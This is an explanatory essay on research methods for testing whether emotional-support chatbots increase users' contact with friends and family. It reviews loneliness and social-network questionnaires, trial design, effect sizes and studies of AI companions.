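# Measuring whether support chatbots strengthen users' offline social ties

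## What would it mean for a chatbot to strengthen someone's ties to other people?

A support chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for emotional support. Some of these chatbots, such as Replika, are sold as companions, and others are sold as wellbeing apps. Many people get similar comfort from general assistants such as ChatGPT, which also count as support chatbots when used this way.

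Some designers want such a chatbot to lead its users back to other people instead of replacing them. Users often describe it in similar terms. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use companions and assistants, found that nearly all its Replika users would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. One of them called the chatbot "more like a complement than a competition", and the paper itself uses the phrase "transitional bridges". But users' descriptions can't establish that a chatbot causes people to reconnect with others, since a person can feel much better after an hour with a chatbot without having spoken to anyone.

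### Which ties, and what about them?

Offline ties are relationships with people outside the chatbot, whether maintained in person, by phone or by message. The word "offline" is slightly misleading, since a text to a sister counts. Health researchers mostly include these forms of contact too. The World Health Organization's plain-language summary, *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), lists texting and video calls among the ways people connect. The isolation index in *Social Connection and Epigenetic Aging* counts a phone call, letter or email the same as a visit. A conversation with the chatbot about the sister doesn't count, however helpful it was. "In-person contact" refers only to face-to-face meetings.

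Researchers usually split social connection into structure, function and quality. *Social connection and cognitive health* (DeAngelis, Burnside and colleagues, 2026) defines all three, which can be illustrated with a user's sister. Structure is how many ties a person has and how often they are in touch, so it would include having a sister who calls on Sundays. Function is what a tie provides, such as comfort, money or advice. It includes help that nobody has asked for yet, such as the sister's willingness to lend the deposit for a flat. Quality is how the relationship feels, good and bad, such as whether the calls are warm or end in a row about their mother.

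A person can have many ties without getting good support from them or having good relationships. *Patterns of Social Connection Among Older Adults in England* sorted people into five clusters, one of which had plenty of ties but poor support and mixed quality, perhaps because these people were in complicated relationships. Other people got all the support they needed from a small circle. The study did not find the reverse case, strong support or quality with hardly any ties. If that holds for chatbot users, who are often much younger, then a user with almost no ties needs more of them before anything else can improve, while a user with many ties may need better conversations with the people they already know. A chatbot could help the second user a lot without increasing their number of ties.

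Loneliness fits awkwardly into the scheme. DeAngelis and colleagues classify it under quality, whereas *Social connection and mortality in UK Biobank* classifies it under function. A study could therefore report that a chatbot improved the "function" of people's social connections when it measured only whether they felt less lonely.

### Lonely, isolated, or both

Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. Social isolation means having few relationships or little contact, however the person feels about it. A student who thinks none of her five housemates really knows her is lonely but not isolated. A widower who sees a neighbour twice a month and hears from his son at Christmas is isolated, but if he likes it that way, he isn't lonely.

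Neither case is rare. Hajdúk, Cviková and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of social disconnection in the general adult population*, surveyed 3,006 Slovak adults and classed 25.3% as lonely and 19.1% as isolated, but only about 9% as both. So roughly 16% were lonely but not isolated, and another 10% were isolated but not lonely. The overlap depends on whom researchers survey and where they set the thresholds. A stricter cut-off for loneliness reduces the lonely share of the Slovak sample to 5.2%. In *Disentangling social isolation, loneliness, and later-life cognitive function for older adults*, 55% of lonely older Americans were also isolated, compared with 34.8% of lonely Slovaks. About a quarter of the older Americans who did not feel lonely were isolated too.

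When a chatbot claims to reconnect people, a fall in its users' loneliness is weak evidence that they have more contact with others. Someone can feel less lonely while the number of people in their life stays the same.

### From a suggestion to a tie

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she feels cut off. For the conversation to strengthen a tie, five things have to happen:

1. The chatbot suggests that she get in touch with someone, say an old friend.
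2. She intends to do it.
3. She does it, and the friend responds.
4. They stay in touch.
5. The tie grows: they become closer, or come to rely on each other, or a lapsed friendship becomes a current one.

People drop out at every step, and many drop out between intending to do something and doing it. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses in which roughly half of people who intended to adopt a health behaviour didn't. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reviews experiments that changed people's intentions, and reports that medium-to-large changes in intention led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. Much of this research is about exercise and health, so it applies only loosely to phoning a friend.

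Lara Aknin and Gillian Sandstrom ran a much closer test in *People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends* (2024). They recruited people who had lost touch with someone they would be happy to hear from, had that person's contact details, and thought the person would like to hear from them. In one experiment, 453 participants spent two minutes drafting a message to that person and then had a minute to send it. Only 27.8% said they had sent it. Other people who read a description of one version of the experiment guessed, on average, that 56.6% would send the message, about double the true figure for that version.

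Encouragement did not help. In a second experiment, some participants had time to draft a note and also read that the gesture was kind, low in risk and likely to please the friend more than they expected. Of these, 35.0% sent a message, compared with 42.3% of a control group given neither the drafting time nor the reassurance, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice did help. Of the participants who first spent three minutes messaging current friends and acquaintances, 53% then contacted the old friend, compared with 31% of those who first spent three minutes browsing social media.

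A chatbot that tells a user her friend would love to hear from her is doing roughly what the unsuccessful encouragement did. Weeks of conversation may well be more persuasive than a paragraph in an online survey, and a chatbot could also give her a chance to practice. But she still might not call her friend, even if the advice is good.

A single phone call also doesn't create a new tie. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, surveyed 355 adults who had recently moved home and followed 112 first-year students. As the University of Kansas reported in *How to make friends?* (2018), he estimated that an acquaintance becomes a casual friend after about 50 hours together, a friend after about 90 and a close friend after more than 200. The figures are rough because they rely on people's own estimates of their time. But at two hours a week, the first 50 hours take about six months, so a four-week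 study would detect few new friendships however well the chatbot worked. Existing ties, such as one with a sister, should respond faster because the relationship is already there. Aknin and Sandstrom suggest that reviving an old friendship is probably more efficient than starting a new one.

Chat logs record only the early part of this sequence. A company can see that its chatbot made the suggestion, and it can often see the user's intention too, as when she types that she will text her friend tonight. The contact itself happens in another app or in person. Some users come back and describe what happened, but the company then has only self-reports, and only from the users who returned. A user who stops opening the chatbot may have reconnected with her friends or may have found the chatbot useless, and the log looks the same either way. Aknin and Sandstrom let participants answer "maybe later"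 but decided in advance to count it as "no", because they wanted to measure behaviour. An analyst who counts "I'll text her tonight" as a success is treating a stated intention as behaviour.

### Compared with what?

Even a perfect record of a user's calls and visits would leave out half of what the question needs. The quantity to estimate is:

**effect = the user's ties with the chatbot − the ties the same user would have had without it**

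Both terms refer to the same person over the same period, so nobody can observe both. The missing term, the counterfactual, matters because social lives change for many reasons. A student who starts using a chatbot in her first week at university will probably know more people by December, but she would have without the chatbot too.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely, and they also socialized slightly less with real people. The trial can't show whether the chatbot took the place of company, because every participant had one. The researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

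In the same trial, people who chatted more ended up lonelier and socialized less, but this comparison doesn't show whether chatting was the cause. Chatting may have replaced time with other people, or people with free evenings may have had more time to chat.

Random assignment solves this problem, within limits. If a lottery decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will be alike on average at the start in how shy they are, how many friends they have, whether they are about to move house, and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The average outcome in the group without the chatbot then estimates what would have happened to the other group without it. Comparing the groups gives an average effect but reveals little about any one person. An average of zero could mean that nothing happened, or that half the users gained friends and the other half lost them. Random assignment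 also doesn't correct for unhappy users dropping out of one group faster, or for people in the comparison group using a different chatbot on their own.

The comparison also has to match the question. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to nine ways of using ChatGPT, which differed in whether people typed or spoke and in what they talked about. That design can show whether a voice chatbot does better than a text one, but not whether either does better than no chatbot. This gap is common. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) identifies a four-week randomized trial and a 12-month panel as the strongest studies raising the concern that AI companions harm social skills or replace human company, and notes that neither had a group without AI. Random assignment was also uncommon in older work on technology and loneliness. In *A Systematic Review on Technology-Supported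 Interventions to Improve Old-Age Social Wellbeing*, Ibarra, Baez and colleagues (2020) found 25 interventions for older adults, of which five randomly assigned individuals and one randomly assigned whole groups.

### How big is 0.2 SD?

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardized effect, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

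In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants' socializing scores at the start averaged 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 5, with an SD of 0.92, so an effect of 0.2 SD would be about 0.18 points. The average would change that much if 18 of every 100 people moved up one point and the rest stayed the same. For loneliness, measured on a scale from 1 to 4 with an SD of 0.77, the same effect would be about 0.15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the chatbot would do better than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

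The practice experiment is a useful reference point for yes-or-no outcomes. The share of people who contacted an old friend rose from 31% to 53%, an effect of 0.46 SD. An effect of 0.2 SD from the same starting point would have raised it to about 40%. Across a product with millions of users, that would mean many more messages to old friends. But no single user would notice an effect that small in her own life, and fairly ordinary flaws in a study could produce it.

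### Four patterns

A chatbot can reduce a user's loneliness, increase their contact with other people, do both, or do neither. A rise or fall here means a change relative to the comparison group. If everyone sees less of their friends during exams, but chatbot users cut back less than the others, the chatbot has raised their contact.

| | Human contact rises | Human contact does not rise |
|---|---|---|
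| **Loneliness falls** | Bridging with relief | Substitution; also displacement if contact drops |
| **Loneliness does not fall** | Bridging without relief | No benefit; displacement if contact drops |

Bridging happens when a chatbot causes an increase in the number or quality of a user's human ties, or in how often the user has contact with those people. It can happen without relief, for instance when someone joins a club but feels awkward there for the first two months. An evaluator shouldn't dismiss that gain, since the WHO warns that isolation can damage health even in people who don't mind being isolated.

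Substitution means that the chatbot meets the social need itself, so the user feels better while her human ties stay the same or shrink. That relief has value, especially for someone who has nobody to call, but a company can't cite it as evidence of bridging. A loneliness questionnaire alone can't distinguish substitution from bridging, because users can feel less lonely in both cases.

Displacement is a loss of human contact that the chatbot causes, whether or not the user feels better. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports on a participant who felt less like talking to her boyfriend once she had an AI companion, and on others who spent more and more time with theirs at the expense of friends. These accounts show how users might experience displacement, but not how common it is or whether those relationships were already fading.

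The table can misclassify users if "contact" means only the number of calls and meetings. A user whose chatbot helps her argue less with her husband may not see him more often. If she also feels less lonely, a simple count would put her under substitution even though her marriage has improved. The table therefore needs a measure of the quality of contact as well as a count.

The table also leaves out the people on the other end of these ties. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) points out that a companion can take up a user's social attention without involving another person, which may leave less company for the people around her. If she stops calling a friend on Sundays, the friend loses those calls too, but a trial that surveys only chatbot users won't measure the effect on him.

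## Do loneliness and support questionnaires show that ties have grown?

A loneliness questionnaire can take as little as a minute, so it is the easiest way to check on users' social lives. The main questionnaires measure loneliness well, but none includes a question about whether the person has recently seen or phoned anyone, and a chatbot can improve the score without changing the user's offline ties.

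### The UCLA scale

The most popular questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *What works in interventions targeting loneliness* (Morrish, Choudhury and Medina-Lara, 2023) reviewed 22 studies of attempts to reduce loneliness, 15 of which used some version of the scale.

The full scale has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people I can talk to". People rate how often each one applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often or always, depending on the version). Researchers reverse the scores for the positive statements and add up the ratings, so totals run from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more loneliness.

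The scale is very reliable. Internal consistency, one measure of reliability, is usually reported as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when a person's answers to different items fit together. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports alphas of 0.89 to 0.94 across students, nurses, teachers and elderly people. It also reports a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores a year apart, so people who are lonelier than most one year tend to be lonelier than most the next. *Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978) reports the same correlation for the original scale over two months. Parts of the scale can be much less reliable than the whole, though. In *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers, alpha was 0.89 for the total but only 0.52 for one of three subscales.

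None of this shows why a score changes. If a chatbot shifted all of a user's answers in the same direction, alpha would still be high.

Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, cut the scale from 20 statements to three questions because 20 were too many for a phone survey. Interviewers ask how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. The answers are "hardly ever" (1), "some of the time" (2) and "often" (3), so totals run from 3 to 9. Among 2,182 older Americans, alpha was 0.72. *The effect of loneliness on depressive symptoms in the 65+ European population* found 0.69, and *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* found 0.85. These are reasonable figures for three questions. In a second sample, of 229 people from the Chicago area, scores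 on the three items correlated at 0.82 with scores on the full scale, partly because the full scale includes those items.

Hughes and colleagues used the companionship question to replace "I am unhappy being so withdrawn", which they had first picked but found too complicated to ask by phone. The substitution made sense in 2004, but companion apps now sell companionship.

There is also an 8-item form, and *Health and wellbeing outcomes associated with loneliness for people with disability* describes a Chinese version of it. Anyone with a companion app on their phone can easily agree with one of its items, "I can find companionship when I want it". Another item, "I am an outgoing person", is about temperament and may not change even if the user makes several friends.

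Even without chatbots, loneliness scores are only weakly related to how connected people are. Hughes and colleagues compared scores on their three-item scale with facts such as whether people were married, whom they lived with and whether they volunteered. Each was related to loneliness in the expected direction, but none explained more than 5% of the variation. That survey had no direct data on how often people saw their friends. In the Chicago study, researchers did ask about friends and relatives seen at least every two weeks. When they combined this with marriage and group membership, the link to loneliness was again modest.

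### The De Jong Gierveld scale and perceived support

The De Jong Gierveld scale separates emotional loneliness, the lack of an intimate relationship, from social loneliness, the lack of a wider network. The full version has 11 items and is scored from 0 to 11. The manual from VU Amsterdam classes scores of 3 to 8 as moderately lonely and 9 to 11 as strongly lonely. According to the manual, these cut-offs come from interviews with people aged 55 and over and may not suit other samples. Young adults filling in a form inside an app would differ from that group in both age and survey method.

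*A 6-item scale for overall, emotional, and social loneliness* tested a shorter version of the DeJong Gierveld loneliness scale on survey data from 9,448 people. USC's *DeJong Gierveld Loneliness Scale* (2019) lists the six statements. The three emotional ones are about emptiness, missing having people around and feeling rejected. The three social ones are about having plenty of people to rely on, many people to trust completely and enough people to feel close to. People answer "yes", "more or less" or "no".

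The scoring is coarse. Statistics Netherlands' *Loneliness survey* counts "more or less" as a lonely answer on every item, so each item adds either 0 or 1 to a total between 0 and 6. If a user who has nobody she feels close to makes one good friend, her answer to "There are enough people I feel close to" might go from "no" to "more or less", and her score would stay the same.

The social items are still among the more useful ones for detecting bridging, because they all mention people. But whether a user says she has "enough" people depends on how many she wants in her life. If a chatbot meets some of her need for closeness, she may decide that the two friends she already had are enough.

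Perceived social support is a person's belief that others would help or comfort them if needed. A common measure is the Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support, which has 12 statements: four about family, four about friends and four about a "special person". People rate each from 1 to 7, and researchers usually average the ratings. The family and friends items are hard to mistake for questions about a chatbot, but users could take the "special person" to be one. According to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), around 50% of Replika users have a romantic relationship with the chatbot, and some of them would presumably think of it when they answered.

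The family score can also rise without any contact. A chatbot could convince a user that her sister would lend her money, which would raise her score even if the two hadn't spoken. That belief might make her more likely to call, but only a question about contact itself, such as the Lubben scale's question about how many relatives a person sees or hears from, could show whether she did.

### How a chatbot can lower the score by itself

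Suppose a user often feels that she lacks companionship, and some of the time feels left out and isolated. On the three-item scale she scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. She starts talking to a companion app every evening. A month later she hardly ever feels that she lacks companionship, and her other two answers haven't changed. Her score is now 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but she hasn't seen or called anyone new, or seen more of the people she already knew.

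That is a big change, about 1.5 times the standard deviation of 1.34 points among the older Americans. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression* notes that studies most often call people lonely if they score above 4 or above 6. She still counts as lonely under the lower cut-off but no longer does under the higher one.

If only 13 out of every 100 users had the same two-point fall as she did and nobody else changed, the group's average would fall by about 0.2 SD, which would be a respectable result.

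Suppose another user also starts at 7 but joins a choir. She still often wishes for more companionship but now hardly ever feels left out or isolated, so she scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, the same as the first user. Comparing their separate answers would help a little, but a chatbot can also make someone feel less isolated.

Items differ in how easily a chatbot could change the answer:

| Item | Scale | Could the answer improve with no new human contact? |
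|---|---|---|
| Lacking companionship | UCLA, 3- and 20-item | Yes, if the chatbot feels like company |
| Finding companionship when wanted | UCLA, 8- and 20-item | Yes, since the chatbot is always available |
| "No one really knows me well" | UCLA, 20-item | Yes, if the user feels the chatbot knows her |
| A general sense of emptiness | De Jong Gierveld | Yes, since the item doesn't mention people |
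| Enough people to feel close to | De Jong Gierveld | Yes, if she now wants fewer people |
| "I feel part of a group of friends" | UCLA, 20-item | Less easily, though she may see old friends differently |
| Support from family | Perceived support | Yes, if the chatbot changes what she believes about them |

### Can researchers reword the items to exclude AI?

To fix this, researchers could ask "How often do you feel that you lack human companionship?" or tell people at the start to leave AI out of their answers. Either would probably help, but a reworded scale is in effect a new one, and the evidence for the original may not apply to it.

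Hughes and colleagues made fairly modest changes to the items they kept, turning statements into questions and cutting the possible answers from four to three. They still checked alpha again and confirmed that people with higher scores reported more depression and stress, and that the scores were only weakly linked to things like energy and motivation. A version that excludes AI would need similar checks, plus a test of whether people can follow the instruction to exclude it. Someone who feels less lonely because of last night's conversation with a chatbot may not be able to work out how lonely she would feel without it.

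Rewording also makes it harder to compare results with published figures. The average total on the three items was 3.89 in the national American sample and 6.1 in the Chicago one. The samples were different, but people in Chicago also had four possible answers for each item instead of three, so the maximum was 12 instead of 9. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a Japanese survey, also used the 12-point format. Small differences in wording can matter too. The 1996 paper on the full scale found that people's answers depend partly on whether a statement is positive or negative.

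Comparisons with published figures matter less in a randomized trial, because both groups answer the same questions. But telling participants to ignore AI reveals what the study is about, and they may then give the answers they think the researchers want (a demand effect). The instruction may also confuse participants who haven't been using a chatbot.

A reasonable compromise is to ask the original questions first and the human-only ones afterwards. If a user's original score falls by two points and her human-only score doesn't change, the chatbot is probably meeting the need itself. If both fall, she feels better about the people in her life, although she may not have seen them any more often.

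### Less lonely for an evening, or for good?

Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show that a chatbot can lower scores on these items. Their paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), is a revised version of a 2024 working paper.

In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with an AI they believed was a person, texting another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Everyone rated the three UCLA items just before and just after, according to how they felt at that moment. Loneliness fell by 0.25 SD among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 0.24 SD among those who texted a person. It didn't change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose by 0.15 SD among those who did nothing.

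The researchers had told everyone not to do anything else social during the session, so the chatbot group's loneliness scores fell without any contact with other people.

With only 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the paper's description of the chatbot as "on par" with another person is loose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that a human peer may also offer other benefits, such as a connection to a wider social network. The test ended after 15 minutes, which is too soon to see whether a stranger would introduce a participant to their friends.

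Another experiment lasted a week. Its main analysis included 314 people who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session, and 362 people who only rated their loneliness once a day. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot group's average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it (0.20 SD).

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted. Scores in the chatbot group fell by only about one point a day. If each fall of about six points had carried over to the next day, the average would have been close to zero by the end of the week. Scores in the comparison group, which had no chatbot, fell by about 1.4 points a day. The researchers suggest this may be because the daily check-ins felt caring.

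People in the chatbot group were less lonely after their sessions than people in the comparison group, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days. But this compares people who have just finished a pleasant chat with people who haven't. Chatbot users' loneliness before each session, which averaged 36.6, is a better measure of a lasting effect. The comparison group averaged 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five, so there is little sign that the chatbot users were less lonely between sessions.

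According to the paper's 2024 abstract, the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the published abstract, this became "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

The size of the effect also depended on the comparison. In an experiment with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with a companion chatbot and by 2.1 points after the same time with a formal, task-focused assistant. It did not change significantly after a session with a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion's advantage was 0.50 SD over the limited bot and 0.38 SD over the assistant. Most of this advantage seemed to come from people feeling heard.

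People usually want to feel heard by their friends, so these results look more like substitution than bridging. They don't rule out bridging, because De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure what happened to participants' friendships. Future research could test whether chatbots make people more willing to have similar conversations with other humans. Longer comparisons have begun to appear. *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares a chatbot with a human peer.

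### Ten weeks less lonely, with the same number of people

Loneliness can also fall for longer than an evening while a person's network stays the same size. In *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, Seewer, Skoko and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 243 lonely adults in German-speaking countries to three groups. An online self-help programme with weekly messages from a human coach was given to 98 of them, 97 got the same programme with automated messages, and 48 went on a waiting list. The programme had nine modules based on cognitive behavioural therapy, on topics such as self-compassion and social skills, and did not include a chatbot.

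The researchers measured loneliness with a nine-item UCLA form, which runs from 9 to 36, and network size with a questionnaire called the Social Network Index. These are the averages at the start and their estimates for ten weeks later:

| Group | Loneliness | Network size |
|---|---|---|
| Programme with a coach | 24.0 → 20.5 | 10.6 → 11.1 |
| Programme with automated messages | 24.7 → 21.9 | 11.3 → 11.7 |
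| Waiting list | 24.2 → 23.1 | 11.5 → 12.0 |

After ten weeks, the two programme groups combined were 0.57 SD less lonely than the waiting-list group. Networks grew by about half a person on average in all groups, including the waiting list. There was no sign of extra growth in the programme groups, but the trial was too small to rule out a gain of one or two people per participant.

So a fall in loneliness of more than half a standard deviation is not evidence that people's networks have grown. Seewer and colleagues think people's attitude to themselves and the quality of their relationships may matter more for loneliness than how many relationships they have. Their participants' ties may well have improved in ways the index missed. People in the programme reported less avoidance of social situations than people on the waiting list, a difference of 0.32 SD, so they may have seen the same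 friends more often or enjoyed seeing them more.

A similar fall in loneliness among a chatbot's users would be even weaker evidence of bridging, because a chatbot can keep people company in a way the online modules couldn't. In that respect, it is more like the coaches, who spent about 17 minutes a week on each participant. People with a coach ended up 0.42 SD less lonely than people with automated messages, but their networks grew no faster. Feeling understood by the coach may have reduced their loneliness directly, or they may have worked harder because someone was checking. They spent an average of 563 minutes in the programme, compared with 370 for the other group.

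Two details make the loneliness result less certain. First, 61 of the 195 people in the programme groups didn't complete the final questionnaires, compared with two of the 48 on the waiting list. Second, Seewer and colleagues also asked directly, "Do you feel lonely?" Answers improved in all three groups, by 0.56 SD even on the waiting list, and the improvements didn't differ significantly between groups. If they had used only the direct question, they might have concluded that the programme didn't work.

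### How much do loneliness interventions usually help?

Of the 22 studies that Morrish and colleagues reviewed, 14 reported a reduction in loneliness, five were unclear and three found no reduction. One of those three was a Dutch study of conversational agents for older adults, published in 2022. The reviewers decided not to calculate an average effect, partly because the programmes and study designs varied so much.

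Trials of online self-help are probably the closest comparison for a chatbot. In two earlier Swedish trials cited by Seewer and colleagues, coached programmes beat a waiting list by 0.77 and 0.71 SD. In their own trial, the effect was 0.80 SD with a coach and 0.34 SD with automated messages, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. A chatbot company should probably expect smaller effects among its ordinary users, because Seewer and colleagues' participants were very lonely at the start and, having volunteered for a ten-week programme, were probably more motivated than most people.

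The falls of 0.20 to 0.25 SD after a chat with an AI companion can't be compared directly with these larger figures, because they show how much people's feelings changed in 15 minutes. A fairer test would compare chatbot users with a waiting-list group after ten weeks, when the users hadn't just been chatting. If they were 0.5 SD less lonely, the chatbot would be working about as well as a decent self-help programme, but its users might still have the same number of friends as before.

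## How can a person's relationships and contacts be counted?

Researchers can ask users to count the people in their lives and see whether the number grows, but loneliness scales are more common. Ibarra and colleagues reviewed 25 technology programmes for older adults. Seventeen used a UCLA or De Jong Gierveld scale to assess people at the start, and only two reported larger networks.

Some surveys count people, while others count conversations or hours. A chatbot could change one of these without changing the others.

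### Scoring the Lubben scale

The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends. Brandeis University's *Lubben Social Network Scale* gives the wording. People say how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help. Each answer scores 0 for no one, 1 for one person, 2 for two, 3 for three or four, 4 for five to eight, and 5 for nine or more, so totals run from 0 to 30.

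*Performance of an abbreviated version of the Lubben Social Network Scale* (Lubben, Blozik and colleagues, 2006) tested these questions as a quick way to screen older people for isolation. According to PhenX Toolkit's *Social Support* (2016), people who score below 12 in total are considered socially isolated, and those who score below 6 on the family or friends half have "marginal" ties to that group. By those cut-offs, 20% of the older people surveyed in Hamburg were at risk of isolation, compared with 15% in London and 11% in Solothurn, Switzerland.

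Suppose a user hears from her mother and her sister about once a month each. She confides only in her sister but could ask either for help. She sees four friends at least monthly, confides in one of them and could ask two for help.

| Question | Relatives | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Sees or hears from at least monthly | 2 people = 2 points | 4 people = 3 points |
| Can talk to about private matters | 1 person = 1 point | 1 person = 1 point |
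| Could call on for help | 2 people = 2 points | 2 people = 2 points |
| **Subtotal** | **5** | **6** |

Her total is 11, so she counts as isolated. Suppose a chatbot persuades her to call her sister, and the two start talking every day instead of once a month. Her score is still 11, because her sister was already one of the two relatives she heard from monthly.

A longer, 12-question version would do better because it includes a question about how often the user is in touch with the relative she has most contact with, scored from 1 for monthly to 5 for daily. If her new calls to her sister raised that from monthly to daily, her total would rise by four points out of 60. But if she already called her mother every day, the new calls wouldn't change that answer. The 18-question version in Boston College's *Lubben Social Network Scale* adds questions about neighbours but has the same limitation.

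The scale also hides some gains because it groups answers. If the user makes a fifth friend whom she sees monthly, her total rises to 12 and she no longer counts as isolated. If she had started with three friends, a fourth would not have raised her score for that answer. Someone with six friends would need three more to gain a point. The grouping is reasonable for a screening tool, since the difference between no friends and one matters more than the difference between six and seven. It is less suitable for a chatbot trial in which many participants already have a fair number of friends.

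The scale is better at detecting revived ties, because a single phone call puts a lapsed friend back on the list of people heard from that month. So a user could gain a point for one call to an old friend and nothing for a month of daily calls to a sister.

### Cohen's Social Network Index

The Social Network Index comes from research on whether people with more varied social ties are more resistant to colds. In *Social Ties and Susceptibility to the Common Cold*, Cohen, Doyle and colleagues (1997) asked 276 healthy volunteers about 12 types of social tie, gave them nasal drops containing a cold virus, and monitored who became ill.

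The Social Network Index covers roles such as spouse, parent, close friend, neighbour, volunteer and group member. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Scoring the Social Network Index*, a role counts if the respondent has contact with at least one person in it every two weeks. The number of roles counted gives a diversity score from 0 to 12. A separate network size score is the total number of people contacted that often. The answer options limit this total. In the version used by *Cross-sectional study of the association of social relationship resources with Staphylococcus aureus*, for instance, the highest answer for close friends was "seven or more" and the maximum network size was 75.

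If a user spoke to their sister monthly, she wouldn't count. If they started speaking daily, she would add one person to the network and could add a role. But if they already spoke weekly, the change to daily contact wouldn't affect the score. The self-help trial by Seewer and colleagues could therefore have missed extra contact with existing friends.

The index can also make early progress look bigger than it is. If the user joins a choir and talks to six people there every week, her network grows by six, even if none of them is a friend yet. Her Lubben score wouldn't change until she considered one of them a friend.

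Trials of chatbots would need to adapt the wording of the standard questions, which are about seeing people or talking to them on the phone. Someone who keeps up with her sister entirely by text might leave her sister out. *Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness* used a version that included instant messaging.

The recall period varies too. ARIC's *Social Network Index Form* (2015), from a long-running American heart study, covers the last six months. *Resilience during uncertainty?* asked people about the previous two weeks of a COVID-19 lockdown. At the end of an eight-week chatbot trial, more than two-thirds of a six-month recall period would predate the trial.

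### Name generators and the missing confidants

A name generator is a question that asks people to list specific individuals, such as those with whom they discuss important matters. Follow-up questions cover each person on the list. In one PhenX Toolkit protocol, respondents say who each person is to them, with options such as fellow student or counsellor, and what that person does for them, such as listening when they are upset or lending them money.

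Follow-up questions can pick up changes that the Lubben scale misses. *Personal Networks and Mortality Risk in Older Adults* used the question "How often are you in touch with [name]?", with answers from 1 (never) to 8 (daily). The user's daily calls to her sister would show up clearly. However, that study averaged the answers across all of a person's contacts, which would be a mistake in a chatbot trial. If the user talked to her sister daily, making a new friend whom she saw monthly would lower her average. Following each named person separately would be better, and would also show whether the tie with the sister had grown.

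The best-known warning about name generators comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In 1985 and again in 2004, interviewers asked people to name those they had discussed important matters with in the past six months. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) reported that the average had fallen from about three names to about two, and that the share of people who named nobody had risen from about a tenth to almost a quarter. Many readers took this to mean that Americans were losing their closest friends.

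The sociologist Claude Fischer argued in 2009 that the fall in the number of confidants people named was probably an artifact of the survey. In *Social Isolation in America: An Artifact* (2013), Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin found that the number of names depended heavily on who did the interview. Some interviewers in 2004 had recorded implausibly high numbers of people with no confidants. Since each name led to more questions, an interviewer who recorded none would finish sooner. Networks may still have shrunk over those two decades, but the survey is poor evidence of it.

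Even without interviewers, participants in an online trial can learn the same shortcut of naming fewer people. By the second survey, they know that each name brings another set of questions. The comparison between groups is still fair if both tire of this equally, but people who have also had to chat with a bot every day may be more tired, and could appear to have lost friends. Researchers could remove the incentive by asking people who name nobody an equal number of other questions.

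Chatbots create another problem, since a user may well discuss important matters with one. If she puts it on her list, a follow-up question about who each "person" is would catch the mistake. The list is harder to interpret if she leaves the chatbot off and a friend disappears too, because she may still see him every week but no longer confide in him. Her list would get shorter while an equally accurate count of her meetings stayed the same.

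### Diaries, time use and experience sampling

Other methods record what happened on a particular day. In a contact diary, people note whom they talked to, either as it happens or in the evening. In *Sociability and susceptibility to the common cold* (2003), 334 volunteers did something similar, describing their daily interactions in six evening interviews as well as filling in questionnaires about their networks.

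In time-use surveys, people go through the previous day and report how long each activity took and who was with them. In experience sampling, they answer short surveys once or several times a day about what has just happened. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, sent ChatGPT users 11 daily surveys during a trial in which some of them stopped using AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day. Participants reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing and working. Recording work time helps researchers see whether extra time with people replaced work.

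These methods can pick up a change within days. If the user starts calling her sister every day, the sister appears in every daily report instead of about one in 30, and ten-minute calls would add 70 minutes of social time a week.

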